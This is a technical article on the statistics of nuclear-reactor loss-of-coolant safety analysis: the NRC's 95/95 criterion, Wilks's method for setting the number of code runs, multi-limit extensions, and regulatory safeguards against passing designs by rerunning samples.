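Suppose a plant has two cooling systems, either of which should be enough, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail in about 1 in 10,000 large breaks. Exactly one fails in about 2 in 100, which is the situation the analysis assumes. If the temperature exceeds the limit in 5 percent of those cases, the most the criterion allows, uncertainty in the calculation would contribute about 1 chance in 1,000 per large break, ten times as much as the loss of both systems.

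The balance changes if the systems can fail together, for example because of the same maintenance error. If one failure in ten disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 1,000 and the two contributions become roughly equal. Both estimates also assume that the limit is almost never exceeded when both systems work. Both systems work about 98 percent of the time, so even a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding the limit then would add another 1 in 1,000.

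These figures don't show that the NRC was wrong. Many plants are well below the 5 percent ceiling, as in the Westinghouse demonstration described earlier, where the 95th percentile was more than 600°F below the limit. Emergency cooling may also still work even if the limit is exceeded. But the criterion guarantees neither margin, and an owner who uses a new analysis to justify higher power may use up some of the margin below the limit. The rarity of large breaks is probably a stronger defense. If such a break happens once in 100,000 years of operation, and the chance of exceeding the limit afterward is 1 in 1,000, a break would lead to exceeding the limit once in 100 million years.

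The NRC limited its approval to large breaks, and its argument does not necessarily apply to other cases. If an analyst stopped assuming an equipment failure but kept the 95 percent level, the 5 percent allowance would apply to the usual situation, in which all the equipment works. In the hypothetical plant, that would permit an exceedance in almost 5 of every 100 large breaks, about 50 times the previous figure. In a system that relied on natural circulation and had few parts that could fail, uncertainty about the physics might be the main threat to reliability. In either case, a regulator would need to demand more than 95 percent or find another reason to accept that level.

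Small breaks are more frequent than large ones, so rarity is a weaker justification for accepting 95 percent. The NRC still applies 95 percent to them in its 1989 guide, arguing that the risk from small breaks depends mainly on whether operators recognize the accident and whether the equipment is available and used correctly. That argument is plausible for small breaks in existing plants, but it would need new support for another type of accident or machine.

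The NRC explains why 95 percent of outcomes is enough, but in the 2004 evaluation it accepts Westinghouse's choice of 95 percent confidence without explaining why. Justifying that confidence level would require weighing the computing time for more runs against the risk that a poor design passes because of an unlucky sample.

### Proposed changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals in the United States have concerned the safety limits, and which accidents need an uncertainty analysis, more than the number 95. An earlier attempt to rewrite the limits ended in April 2024, when the Commission returned a draft final rule to the staff eight years after receiving it. In 2022, Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to drop the limits on temperature and oxidation. According to the Federal Register (2025), he proposed instead limiting the share of fuel rods that rupture to 1 percent in small breaks and 10 percent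 in large ones, and cited German practice as a precedent. The NRC denied the petition in *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), saying it was already pursuing an approach based on risk and performance.

The July 2026 proposal described earlier would formalize that approach by adding an optional section, 50.46a, and dividing breaks at a "transition break size". In existing pressurized-water reactors, this would be the size of the largest pipe attached to the main coolant loop, which typically has an inside diameter of 10 to 11 inches, compared with about 30 inches for the main loop.

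For breaks up to the transition size, the proposal would keep the phrase "high level of probability", which the NRC again explains as 95 percent, citing its 1989 guide. It does not add a confidence level. For larger breaks, the proposal would drop the uncertainty requirement. An owner analyzing these breaks also would not have to assume an equipment failure or the loss of outside electrical power, and could count on equipment that does not meet the usual safety standards.

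The proposal would thus remove both the 95 percent requirement that the NRC was defending in 2004 and the assumed equipment failure it relied on to do so. The justification is that the largest pipes rarely break. The NRC started from the break size that experts expected about once in 100,000 reactor-years, using a 95th-percentile estimate of the frequency, and then raised the boundary to allow for other causes and for the design of real piping. Separate draft guidance on which accidents a plant's design must handle would similarly sort accidents by the upper 95 percent confidence bound on their frequency, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

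For the largest breaks, the statistical caution would therefore apply to the frequency of the accident instead of the temperature of the fuel. That frequency is hard to measure because the few ruptures on record have involved pipes less than 2 inches across. The NRC had to estimate it from expert judgment, models, and data on cracks and leaks. It repeated parts of this work before making the proposal and concluded that the original estimates were still cautious. The proposal would also require each owner to show that the estimates apply to its plant and to inspect a sample of welds in the largest pipes.

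The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards generally supported the wider package but warned that its breadth and the speed of the work could produce contradictions. The treatment of uncertainty may be one. For events outside the design basis, the draft guidance on sorting accidents calls for realistic methods and an evaluation of the main uncertainties. Proposed section 50.46a would place the largest breaks in that category but require no allowance for uncertainty. The proposal was not final in late October 2026. Even if the NRC adopts it, owners who do not choose the new section will remain under the existing rule, which does not define its "high level of probability".

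## How many computer runs the criterion takes

An analyst can meet the 95/95 criterion with 59 runs of the computer code, without knowing the shape of the temperature distribution. The method comes from factory quality control. Mendizábal Sanz traces it to Walter Shewhart, a founder of that field, who wanted to use a sample of products to set limits that would contain a stated share of everything a factory made. The mathematician Samuel Wilks solved the problem in 1941. GRS began applying Wilks's solution to reactor calculations in the late 1980s, and most realistic accident analyses submitted to regulators now use it.

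### The derivation

Let q be the true 95th percentile of the peak cladding temperature, a fixed number that the analyst does not know. A run with randomly drawn inputs gives a temperature below q with probability 0.95. If the runs are independent, all N of them fall below q with probability 0.95^N, as in the earlier example with 20 runs. When this happens, even the hottest run is too low to serve as a bound. In every other case at least one run reaches q, so the hottest run does too. The hottest run is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with confidence

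1 − 0.95^N

The criterion requires the confidence, 1 − 0.95^N, to be at least 0.95, so 0.95^N must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, which is about 58.4. Fifty-eight runs give a confidence of 94.9 percent and 59 runs give 95.2 percent, so the minimum is 59. Pál and Makai round the result down to 58 in their tables, though they note that engineers use 59.

The number of uncertain inputs does not appear in the formula. For each run, the analyst draws a value for every input, and the code computes one peak temperature from them. The derivation uses only whether that temperature is below q, so 59 runs are enough for 5 inputs or for 500. By comparison, trying a low, middle and high value of each of 20 inputs in every combination would take 3^20 runs, or about 3.5 billion.

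Random sampling takes fewer runs because it answers a narrower question. An analyst can learn little from 59 runs about which input made the hottest run hot, and the runs can easily miss a rare dangerous combination of inputs. In *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, Pál and Makai (2013) propose testing statistical methods on an artificial system in which 1 percent of the possible states break the limit. All 59 runs would miss those states about 55 percent of the time (0.99^59). The criterion allows this because it tolerates up to 5 percent of outcomes above the limit, but an analyst who wants to find the dangerous states needs a different method.

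### Independent draws and continuous outputs

The derivation multiplies probabilities, so it needs independent runs that all draw their inputs from the same distribution. Some popular sampling methods do not meet this condition. In Latin hypercube sampling, the analyst divides the range of each input into as many equally probable slices as there are runs, and uses each slice once. This spreads the sample more evenly, but the value drawn in one run restricts the values available to the others.

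Suppose the temperature depended on only one input and rose steadily with it. A Latin hypercube sample of 20 runs would always include one from the hottest 5 percent of outcomes, so its hottest run would always bound the 95th percentile. The hottest of 20 independent runs would do so only 64 percent of the time. With many interacting inputs, the advantage may be much smaller, and no general formula gives its size. Mendizábal Sanz therefore advises against combining Latin hypercube sampling with Wilks's method. An analyst who did so might well obtain a good bound but could not use 1 − 0.95^N to state its confidence.

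The usual derivation also assumes a continuous output, so two runs almost never give exactly the same temperature. Real outputs can break this assumption. For example, the cladding might never get hotter than its starting temperature in many of the runs, which would then all have the same peak. But according to Mendizábal Sanz, the statisticians Henry Scheffé and John Tukey extended the method to distributions of any kind. Ties can only make the bound more cautious, provided the analyst counts an outcome equal to the bound as covered.

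### Other levels of coverage and confidence

The same argument works for any pair of percentages. The hottest of N runs is high enough if

N ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(coverage)

with both percentages written as fractions. Rounding up gives the following minimum numbers of runs.

| Coverage | 90 percent confidence | 95 percent confidence | 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 22 | 29 | 44 |
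| 95 percent | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99 percent | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Raising the coverage takes many more runs than raising the confidence. Starting from 95/95, an analyst needs about 50 percent more runs to reach 99 percent confidence, but about five times as many to reach 99 percent coverage. At 95 percent confidence, the number of runs is roughly 3 divided by the share of outcomes allowed above the bound, which gives 60 runs for 95 percent coverage and 300 for 99 percent. Coverage of 99.9 percent takes 2,995 runs.

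One sample also supports many statements. Pál and Makai note that the hottest of 59 runs bounds the 95th percentile with 95 percent confidence and the 98th with about 70 percent. By the same formula, it bounds the 90th percentile with 99.8 percent confidence. They consider this lack of a unique answer a serious objection to the method. The objection seems weak, because all of these statements are true together and a regulator can choose in advance which to require. But a standard described only as "59 runs" is incomplete, because the number does not identify the coverage or the confidence.

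### Using the second or third hottest run

The hottest run is often far above the 95th percentile, and an analyst who can afford more runs may use a lower-ranked one instead. The second hottest run is a valid bound if at least two runs reach q. More generally, the kth hottest is valid if at least k runs do. Each run reaches q with probability 0.05, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and the confidence is 1 minus the probability that fewer than k of them reach q:

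1 − Σ C(N, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(N−j), summed from j = 0 to k − 1

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs from N. With k = 1, only the term 0.95^N remains, as before. With k = 2 and 93 runs, the chance that no run reaches q is about 0.85 percent and the chance that exactly one does is about 4.15 percent. These add up to just under 5 percent, so 93 runs are enough.

| Run used as the bound | Minimum runs for 95/95 | Average coverage |
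|---|---|---|
| Hottest | 59 | 98.3 percent |
| Second hottest | 93 | 97.9 percent |
| Third hottest | 124 | 97.6 percent |
| Fourth hottest | 153 | 97.4 percent |

All four choices satisfy the criterion, and the average coverage moves slowly toward 95 percent as the number of runs grows. The extra runs therefore reduce the bound's excess conservatism, and they also make it vary less.

In an example with invented temperatures, an analyst makes 59 runs, and the two hottest reach 1912°F and 1874°F. The bound is the hottest result, 1912°F. The analyst can state with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the possible outcomes are no hotter than this, and the calculation passes because 1912°F is below the 2200°F limit. If the analyst had instead planned 93 runs from the start, and the hottest of the other 34 had reached 1880°F, the bound would be the second-hottest result, 1880°F.

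The longer analysis does not always give a lower bound. If the additional runs had included temperatures of 1940°F and 1925°F, the second hottest of the 93 would have been 1925°F, above the original bound. The analyst has to choose the number of runs and the rank before seeing any results, since picking the more favorable bound afterward would lower the true confidence.

### Counting passes and failures

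The same arithmetic applies to the pass-or-fail form of the criterion, in which the analyst counts only the runs that exceed 2200°F. If more than 5 percent of possible outcomes exceeded the limit, the chance that none of 59 runs would exceed it would be less than 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent. If none of the 59 runs exceeds the limit, the analyst can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the probability of exceeding it is no more than 5 percent.

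Statisticians call the general method the Clopper-Pearson interval. With no failures in N runs, its 95 percent upper confidence limit on the probability of failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is 4.95 percent for 59 runs. With one failure in 59, the limit rises to about 7.8 percent, so the calculation does not meet the criterion. An analyst has to plan 93 runs to allow for one failure, 124 for two and 153 for three, the same numbers as for the second, third and fourth hottest runs.

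These counts should come from the exact binomial formula. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) tabulates how many successes a sample needs, using a normal approximation to the binomial distribution. Its table accepts two failures in 120 runs, but the exact confidence for that result is only about 94 percent, so the approximation errs slightly on the unsafe side.

Counting also works at a threshold that matches none of the measured values. In *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2018) analyze 21 measurements of radioactive cesium on waste objects to find out what share of all the objects exceeds 100 becquerels per square centimeter. They say the major drawback of Wilks's formula is that it gives results only at measured values, the two highest of which are 156.67 and 79.67. Only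 one of the 21 objects exceeded 100, so the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper limit of 20.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. The inequalities they use for this threshold give higher limits, between 23 and 45 percent.

Mendizábal Sanz shows how cautious the Clopper-Pearson limit is by comparing it with a Bayesian calculation. The two agree if the Bayesian calculation starts as though one trial had already failed. With the prior described earlier, which has the effect of one extra success, 58 successful runs are enough.

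The main drawback of counting failures is that it doesn't show how large the margin is. The count is zero whether the hottest run reached 1912°F or 2199°F.

### Several limits at once

An analyst who makes 59 runs and takes the highest value of temperature, oxidation and hydrogen production has a 95/95 bound for each quantity on its own. As with the separate limits discussed earlier, the three bounds together may not meet the 95/95 criterion.

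Abraham Wald extended Wilks's method to this problem in 1943. For three quantities, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Take the highest temperature in the sample as the temperature bound, and set that run aside.
2. Take the highest oxidation among the remaining runs as the oxidation bound, and set that run aside too.
3. Take the highest hydrogen production among the runs that are left as the hydrogen bound.

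The number of runs needed depends on what share of outcomes the bounds leave out. With a single quantity, N results divide the range of outcomes into N + 1 intervals, each containing the same share of outcomes on average. Using the hottest run as the bound leaves out one interval, and using the second hottest leaves out two. Wald showed that each step of his procedure also leaves out one block of outcomes with the same average share. Bounding three quantities takes three steps, so it needs as many runs as using the third hottest run to bound one quantity, which is 124. Two quantities take 93 runs, four take 153 and five take 181.

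This is the source of the 124 runs in ASTRUM, a number that the NRC evaluation gives without deriving it.

The order of the steps can affect the bounds. Suppose the run with the highest temperature, 1912°F, also has the highest oxidation, 6.1 percent, and the second-highest values, 1874°F and 5.4 percent, come from two other runs. Starting with temperature gives bounds of 1912°F and 5.4 percent, while starting with oxidation gives 1874°F and 6.1 percent. Either pair is valid if the analyst chose the order in advance. Reporting the highest value of each quantity, 1912°F and 6.1 percent, avoids the choice and is slightly more cautious.

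#### Why 59 runs can be enough

If the aim is only to show that the plant meets all three limits, 59 runs are enough. The analyst counts a run as a success if it meets every limit and as a failure otherwise. Each run then has a single unknown probability of failure, however many limits there are. If all 59 runs succeed, the analyst can conclude with 95 percent confidence that this probability is at most 5 percent. Pál and Makai call this the sign test and recommend it partly because it works directly for several quantities.

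With 124 runs, the analyst can say that at least 95 percent of outcomes lie below three particular values at the same time, for example 1912°F, 6.1 percent oxidation and 0.3 percent hydrogen. With 59 runs that all meet the three regulatory limits, the analyst can say only that at least 95 percent of outcomes meet those limits. Using the three highest values from the 59 runs as joint bounds would guarantee only 57 percent confidence. Fifty-nine runs are enough for the regulatory limits because the regulator set those limits before the runs, whereas the joint bounds are taken from the runs' results.

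Pál and Makai present the larger number of runs as the correct result of Wilks's formula for two or more quantities. That many runs are needed to bound the quantities' values, but their own sign test shows that compliance can be demonstrated with fewer. A regulator may still have good reasons to ask for the values. The NRC, for instance, requires each plant that uses ASTRUM to report its oxidation and hydrogen results, which a count of successful runs would not provide.

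A compromise that also needs only 59 runs is to apply Wilks's method to the single number described earlier, the largest ratio of any quantity to its limit. If its highest value in 59 runs is 0.87, then with 95 percent confidence at least 95 percent of outcomes have all three quantities at or below 87 percent of their limits. The bounds are then about 1914°F, 14.8 percent oxidation and 0.87 percent hydrogen. Unlike a count, this method gives a margin, but the bounds can be very loose. Here temperature sets the ratio, and the oxidation bound is more than twice the highest value in the example above, 6.1 percent. Mendizábal Sanz notes that dividing by typical values of the quantities, instead of their limits, can give tighter bounds.

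#### Testing the limits separately

When some runs in the sample fail, testing each output separately at the ordinary 95/95 level does not establish that all the outputs meet their limits together. Pál and Makai demonstrate this with 100 simulated runs of a system that has two weakly related outputs. Each output broke its limit twice, in different runs, so four runs failed in all. At 95 percent confidence, each output alone met its limit in at least 93.8 percent of outcomes. The safety of the system depends on both outputs meeting their limits together, which they did in at least 91.1 percent of outcomes.

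Separate tests are acceptable for statistically independent outputs only if the analyst raises the required levels. Two independent outputs that each meet their limit in exactly 95 percent of outcomes both do so in only about 90 percent of outcomes (0.95 × 0.95).

Mendizábal Sanz gives coverage and confidence levels that work whether or not the outputs are independent. The analyst divides each 5 percent allowance by the number of limits, so with two limits, each requires 97.5 percent coverage and 97.5 percent confidence. That takes 146 runs per limit, or 244 per limit if there are three. These tests require many runs, but different analysts can check the limits with different codes. They could not then count joint successes, because no single run would contain all the quantities.

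### Assuming a normal distribution

Wilks's method uses only the ranks of the results. An analyst who can show that the temperatures follow a normal distribution can instead calculate the upper bound from their mean and standard deviation, which usually makes it lower. Suppose the 59 invented runs have a mean of 1540°F and a standard deviation of 160°F. The multiplier for a 95/95 limit with 59 runs is about 2.03, so the bound is 1540 + 2.03 × 160, or about 1865°F, compared with 1912°F from the hottest run.

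There is also no fixed minimum number of runs. For ten runs the multiplier is about 2.91, so the same mean and standard deviation would give a bound of 2006°F, and the calculation would still pass. With Wilks's method, the hottest of ten runs would bound the 95th percentile with only 40 percent confidence.

The saving depends on the shape of the distribution far from its center, where a small sample has few results or none. Blatman and colleagues tested the normal method on a skewed distribution with a long tail of high values, in which exactly 5 percent of values exceeded a threshold. They drew many samples and used each to calculate an upper limit on that percentage. A method with 95 percent confidence should set the limit too low in at most 5 percent of samples. The normal method set it too low in 17 percent of samples of size 10 and 25 percent of those of size 30.

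The larger samples did worse because the normal method adds an allowance for sampling uncertainty that shrinks as the sample grows, while the error from assuming the wrong distribution shape does not. In small samples, the allowance was large enough to offset part of that error.

Normality is hard to check with a small sample, because standard tests of fit treat the data as normal unless the sample shows otherwise, so a small sample passes easily. Mendizábal Sanz argues that a safety analysis should reverse the default here too and make the analyst demonstrate normality. A sample of 59 runs would rarely give convincing evidence about the hottest 5 percent of outcomes, which may be why analysts seeking a regulator's approval mostly prefer Wilks's method even though its bounds are higher.

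The balance is different when each observation takes a long time. Blatman and colleagues also studied drums of radioactive waste that produce hydrogen, where measuring a single drum takes more than a month. They considered inequalities that need weaker assumptions than normality, such as that the distribution has a single peak. In their tests, these gave safer results than the normal method, but they can greatly exaggerate the risk. With only a handful of measurements, an analyst has to accept a strong assumption, a very loose bound or a lower level of confidence.

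### Fitted substitute models

An analyst can also save computing time by using a response surface, the kind of substitute formula that Westinghouse sampled before it adopted ASTRUM. The analyst runs the code at selected combinations of inputs and fits a formula, often a polynomial, that reproduces the resulting temperatures. The formula takes almost no time to evaluate, so the analyst can draw a million random sets of inputs and read the 95th percentile directly. This leaves almost no sampling uncertainty, as with unlimited runs.

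The early realistic analyses worked this way. According to Mendizábal Sanz, the first demonstration of the approach, published in 1989, fitted a formula that calculated peak cladding temperature from the seven most influential inputs.

With this method, the number of inputs does matter. A polynomial with all the linear, squared and pairwise terms for 7 inputs has 36 coefficients, so the analyst needs at least 36 runs of the code to fit it and more to check it. With 20 inputs, it has 231. Analysts therefore leave out the inputs that seem unimportant, and if they misjudge one, the polynomial will understate the spread of temperatures.

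The formula can also be wrong between the points where the analyst ran the code. If the temperature jumps when emergency water arrives a few seconds late, a smooth polynomial may flatten the jump and miss some of the hottest outcomes. Evaluating the polynomial a million times would then give a precise percentile of the wrong distribution. Mendizábal Sanz recommends checking the formula against code runs not used to fit it, and including the uncertainty of the fitted coefficients in the result.

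Newer substitutes for the code, including neural networks, can fit more complicated patterns and handle more inputs. They still need a separate estimate of their error, which Wilks's method doesn't need because it uses the code's own results.

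## What chance and repeated attempts do to the result

A bound taken from the hottest of 59 runs depends on a single result in a small sample. Critics object that the bound is unstable and usually much higher than it needs to be, and that a plant owner can get a lower one by trying again. Each objection is partly right, but only repeated attempts can undermine the criterion's 95 percent confidence.

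### How much the bound varies

In 2005, Pál and Makai tested the method on random draws from a known lognormal distribution instead of the output of a reactor code. The distribution has a long tail of high values, and its 95th percentile was about 27.73, in arbitrary units. They drew a first sample of 58 values, whose maximum was about 45, and then 1,000 more samples of the same size. The maxima of these samples ranged from 22.62 to 132.27, and 224 of them exceeded the first sample's maximum.

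They called this a weakness of the 95/95 method and argued that it required a larger safety margin. In 2013, Pál and Makai restated the objection as a failure of repeatability. They argued that an analyst who repeats a safety analysis should get more or less the same limit, but the maximum of a second sample has an even chance of exceeding the maximum of the first.

The usual reply is that 949 of the 1,000 maxima were above the true percentile of 27.73, almost exactly as many as theory predicts. That success rate is all the method guarantees. Two analysts may still obtain different bounds, and a later run may be hotter. Pál and Makai themselves report the 949 as a sign that the statistics are correct, and they concede that the even chance of a higher second maximum is unsurprising, since it holds for any continuous distribution.

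The figure of 224 mainly reflects the first sample, whose maximum of 45 happened to lie above about 99.5 percent of the distribution. If that maximum had been 28, about 940 of the later maximums would have exceeded it, though 28 would also have been a valid bound. Pál and Makai prove that, before anyone draws the first sample, every count from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. This holds for both a very safe reactor and a dangerous one, so the count cannot help a regulator tell them apart.

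This variation affects how people should use the bound. Suppose a plant's peak cladding temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1540°F and a standard deviation of 160°F, which puts the true 95th percentile at 1803°F. If many analysts each made 59 runs, the middle 90 percent of their bounds would fall between about 1804°F and 2041°F. An engineer who compared two fuel designs by their bounds could easily mistake a lucky sample for a better design. With 153 runs and the fourth-hottest result as the bound, the range would shrink to between about 1804°F and 1919°F.

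#### The sign test

Pál and Makai propose replacing the bound with the sign test, the count of successful runs described earlier. With 100 runs, 99 successes are enough to meet the 95/95 criterion, because they give 95 percent confidence that at least 95.3 percent of outcomes stay below the limit. With 98 successes, that figure is 93.8 percent, which is too low.

In another of their examples, they drew four samples of 100 values from the same lognormal distribution and assumed a safety limit of 40. The highest values in the samples were 33.25, 38.28, 35.88 and 53.05, so an analyst who required the highest value to be below 40 would accept the design on three of the samples and reject it on the fourth. Only about 0.9 percent of the distribution lies above 40, well within the 5 percent that the criterion allows. A sample of 100 has about a 42 percent chance of containing no value above 40 and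 about a 78 percent chance of containing at most one, so the sign test, which allows one, would accept this design much more often.

However, an analyst who used the second-highest of the 100 values as the bound would reach the same decisions as one who used the sign test. The improvement comes from allowing one exceedance, and the sign test is only one way to do that. A count of successes also varies from sample to sample, so the sign test does not make the decision repeatable. Its modest advantage here is that it gives no temperature that a reader could mistake for a fixed property of the plant.

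### How often safe designs fail

A design can meet the criterion comfortably and still fail the test. If 1 percent of a design's outcomes exceed the limit, the chance that none of 59 runs does is only about 55 percent, so almost half of analysts would have to report the design as a failure. The longer plans described earlier, which allow one, two or three exceedances, pass good designs more often. The table gives the chance of passing under each plan.

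| True share of outcomes above the limit | 59 runs, none above | 93 runs, at most one | 124 runs, at most two | 153 runs, at most three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 94 percent | 99.6 percent | over 99.9 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 74 percent | 92 percent | 98 percent | 99 percent |
| 1 percent | 55 percent | 76 percent | 87 percent | 93 percent |
| 2 percent | 30 percent | 44 percent | 55 percent | 63 percent |
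| 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |

All four plans give nearly the same protection against a design at the 5 percent boundary. The 59-run plan takes less computing time than the 124-run plan, but a design must be much better to have the same chance of passing. For a 90 percent chance, no more than about 0.18 percent of the design's outcomes can exceed the limit with 59 runs, compared with about 0.9 percent with 124 runs.

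#### The size of the overestimate

Safe designs can fail the test because the hottest run is usually well above the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, measured this gap for a normal distribution. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory, which was developing a new code for its Advanced Test Reactor. Analyses with the older code used 1,200 runs and assumed normally distributed results, but the new code modeled heat and flow in three dimensions and was too slow to run that many times.

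One simulation study drew 59 values from a normal distribution, kept the highest, and repeated this 10,000 times. On average, the highest value was 2.313 standard deviations above the mean, about 41 percent more than the 1.645 of the true 95th percentile. The study's table places 2.313 at the 99.97th percentile, which is probably a misprint, because the correct figure is about 98.96. The excess fell to 29 percent for the second highest of 93 values, 24 percent for the third highest of 124, and 21 percent for the fourth highest of 153.

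These percentages refer to the distance above the mean, not the temperature. In the plant with a mean of 1540°F and a standard deviation of 160°F, the hottest of 59 runs would average about 1910°F. That is 107°F above the true 95th percentile, or 6 percent of the temperature. With 153 runs, the average excess would be about 55°F.

Using ranks accounts for only part of the excess, since the multiplier for 59 runs is about 2.03 even when the analyst knows that the distribution is normal. More than half of the overestimate comes from requiring 95 percent confidence with so few runs, and the rest comes from not assuming a shape for the distribution. In a later paper on the same reactor, *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, Hallee (2019) recommended 153 runs and judged the remaining 21 percent acceptable in exchange for making far fewer than 1,200.

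#### A lower bound from the same runs

Newer statistical methods are designed to reduce the overestimate without more runs. The calibrated Bayesian method of Pourmohamad and colleagues, described earlier, uses the whole sample instead of only its highest values. They compared it with Wilks's method in 1,000 simulated samples from each of several distributions, at 90 percent confidence instead of the usual 95. With 45 observations from a normal distribution, the average bound on the 95th percentile was 2.03 with their method and 2.21 with Wilks's.

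The gain was much larger for a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. Its true 95th percentile was about 4.5. The new method's bounds averaged 7.2, and Wilks's averaged 12.9. Across all the one-sided tests, the new bounds were high enough in 89 to 91 percent of samples, close to the intended 90 percent.

That is a promising result for an analyst whose code is slow, but the two methods have different guarantees. Wilks's formula is exact for any continuous distribution and any number of independent runs. Pourmohamad and colleagues prove that their method reaches the stated confidence as the sample becomes large, but for small samples they rely on simulations of a few distributions. Wilks's bound can also be too low, but the analyst knows in advance how often.

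#### The case for accepting the overestimate

A regulator can reply that an overestimate adds margin. The bound is on the safe side in about 95 percent of samples, and the owner, who benefits if the bound is lower, can pay for more runs to reduce it. This fits the requirement that the owner prove a design meets the criterion.

The reply is sound, but this kind of margin is unreliable. A sample whose hottest run is below the true percentile provides no margin, and such a sample is the one most likely to let a poor design pass. The margin also varies by chance, so two identical plants may receive very different amounts. A regulator who wants a particular margin would do better to lower the limit or require higher coverage.

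Rejecting a safe design may also force the owner to reduce power or change equipment for no benefit, the kind of waste the NRC cited when it first accepted realistic calculations. It gives even an honest owner a motive to try again, since the owner has good reason to think the design is safe and the sample was unlucky.

### Passing by repetition

The 4.8 percent chance that 59 runs will pass a design just over the 5 percent boundary applies to a single sample. If the analyst draws three separate samples and submits the best, the chance that at least one passes is about 14 percent. With ten samples, it is about 39 percent. The submitted sample looks like an honest one, since it consists of 59 independent runs that all stayed below the limit. The regulator would need to know about the other samples to see that the stated confidence was wrong.

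Repetition mostly helps designs near the boundary. If 10 percent of a design's outcomes exceed the limit, it passes a single attempt only about 0.2 percent of the time and at least one of ten attempts about 2 percent of the time. Repetition also helps good designs, which makes the practice look harmless. A design with 1 percent of its outcomes above the limit passes at least one of three attempts about 91 percent of the time. Rerunning only safe designs would do no damage, but nobody can be sure in advance which designs are safe.

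An analyst can produce the same effect without discarding any runs. Suppose the analyst checks the results after 59, 93, 124 and 153 runs, allowing zero, one, two and three exceedances respectively, and stops as soon as the design passes. Each check is valid by itself, but together they give a design at the 5 percent boundary about an 11 percent chance of passing, more than twice the intended risk.

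Trying many versions of a design creates a similar problem. An owner might change the fuel arrangement after each failure and draw a new sample for each version. If ten versions are all slightly worse than the criterion allows, there is again a 39 percent chance that at least one passes. Testing each version is legitimate because it is a different design, but the one that passes probably had a lucky sample.

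#### Planned second attempts

An analyst can plan for repeated attempts without weakening the criterion by making more runs in each. For up to three attempts, making 80 runs in each instead of 59 keeps the total risk of accepting a design at the boundary below 5 percent. For up to ten attempts, each would need 103 runs.

Another plan is to make 59 runs and, if exactly one exceeds the limit, make 90 more. The design passes if the first 59 contain no exceedance, or if they contain one and the next 90 contain none. This also keeps the risk just under 5 percent. A design with 1 percent of outcomes above the limit would pass about 69 percent of the time and need 89 runs on average. The same design would pass 76 percent of the time under the simpler plan of 93 runs with one exceedance allowed, so the option to stop early offers little advantage.

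### Rules made before the runs

The remedy for repeated attempts is to fix the procedure in advance, including the number of runs, the rank, and the ranges and distributions of the inputs. The analyst should also fix the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, because an analyst who can change the seed can keep drawing new samples until one passes. The same seed always produces the same sequence of draws, so another person can reproduce the sample.

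The final report should then account for every run, including any in which the code crashed. Codes can be more likely to crash under extreme conditions, so replacing crashed runs with new draws could remove some of the hottest outcomes from the sample.

The NRC has imposed rules of this kind on Full Spectrum LOCA, a Westinghouse method that extends the ASTRUM approach to small breaks. *Adaptation of the FULL SPECTRUM LOCA (FSLOCA) Evaluation Methodology to Perform Analysis* (Kobelak, Barber and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the 15 limitations and conditions that came with the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for Westinghouse Electric Company Topical WCAP-16996-P/WCAP-16996-NP* (2016). The eleventh requires the analyst to declare and document the seeds and the inputs before starting the uncertainty analysis, and prohibits changing the seeds afterward.

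The analyst may still change the inputs, but if the purpose is to meet the acceptance criteria, the owner must report the changes, the reasons for them, and the preliminary temperature and oxidation results that prompted them. This lets the NRC see that an earlier attempt failed.

This requirement is important because an analyst can still tailor changes to the sample when the seed is fixed. With the same draws, the analyst knows which run was hottest and can find out which inputs caused it. Suppose that run combined high power with unusually warm emergency water. The owner could promise to keep the water cooler and repeat the analysis with a narrower temperature range. If the owner keeps that promise, the change is a real improvement. But because the analyst chose it to fix the worst run in one sample, it may lower the bound by more than it lowers the true 95th percentile.

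Under the condition, the preliminary results do not have to go through the usual quality checks, and nobody has to archive the information behind them, so an inspector might be unable to reconstruct the first attempt later. A declaration also cannot rule out that the analyst privately tried several seeds before choosing one. A regulator could prevent this by supplying the seed after the owner has submitted the inputs.

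Declaring a procedure in advance helps only if the procedure is specific. *Topical Report WCAP-16996-P, Volumes I, II and III, Revision 1* (2016), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards about the draft approval of Full Spectrum LOCA, criticized the draft's list of conditions for leaving out some of the procedures and inputs that the staff and Westinghouse had agreed on. The draft also relied on instructions for analysts that Westinghouse had not yet written. The committee asked the staff to document the agreements clearly, citing efficient review of later applications. Clear documentation also leaves analysts fewer choices to make after they have seen a result.

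Another condition uses repeated samples to make the test stricter. For larger breaks, the owner must run the whole analysis twice, once with outside electrical power and once without, and both results must meet the limits. A lucky sample in one analysis is not enough to pass a design that is unsafe in the other case. However, the requirement again makes safe designs more likely to fail. If each analysis used 59 independent runs and 1 percent of outcomes exceeded the limit in both cases, the design would pass both only about 31 percent of the time.

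Kobelak and colleagues proposed keeping the rule about seeds and inputs in a newer method for predicting whether the cladding of heavily used fuel would rupture. They treated the requirement to report preliminary results as not applicable, perhaps because the new method does not itself show compliance with the emergency cooling rule. But owners still have an incentive to rerun a failed calculation, because a finding that the cladding stays intact can spare them a difficult analysis of where the fuel fragments would go.

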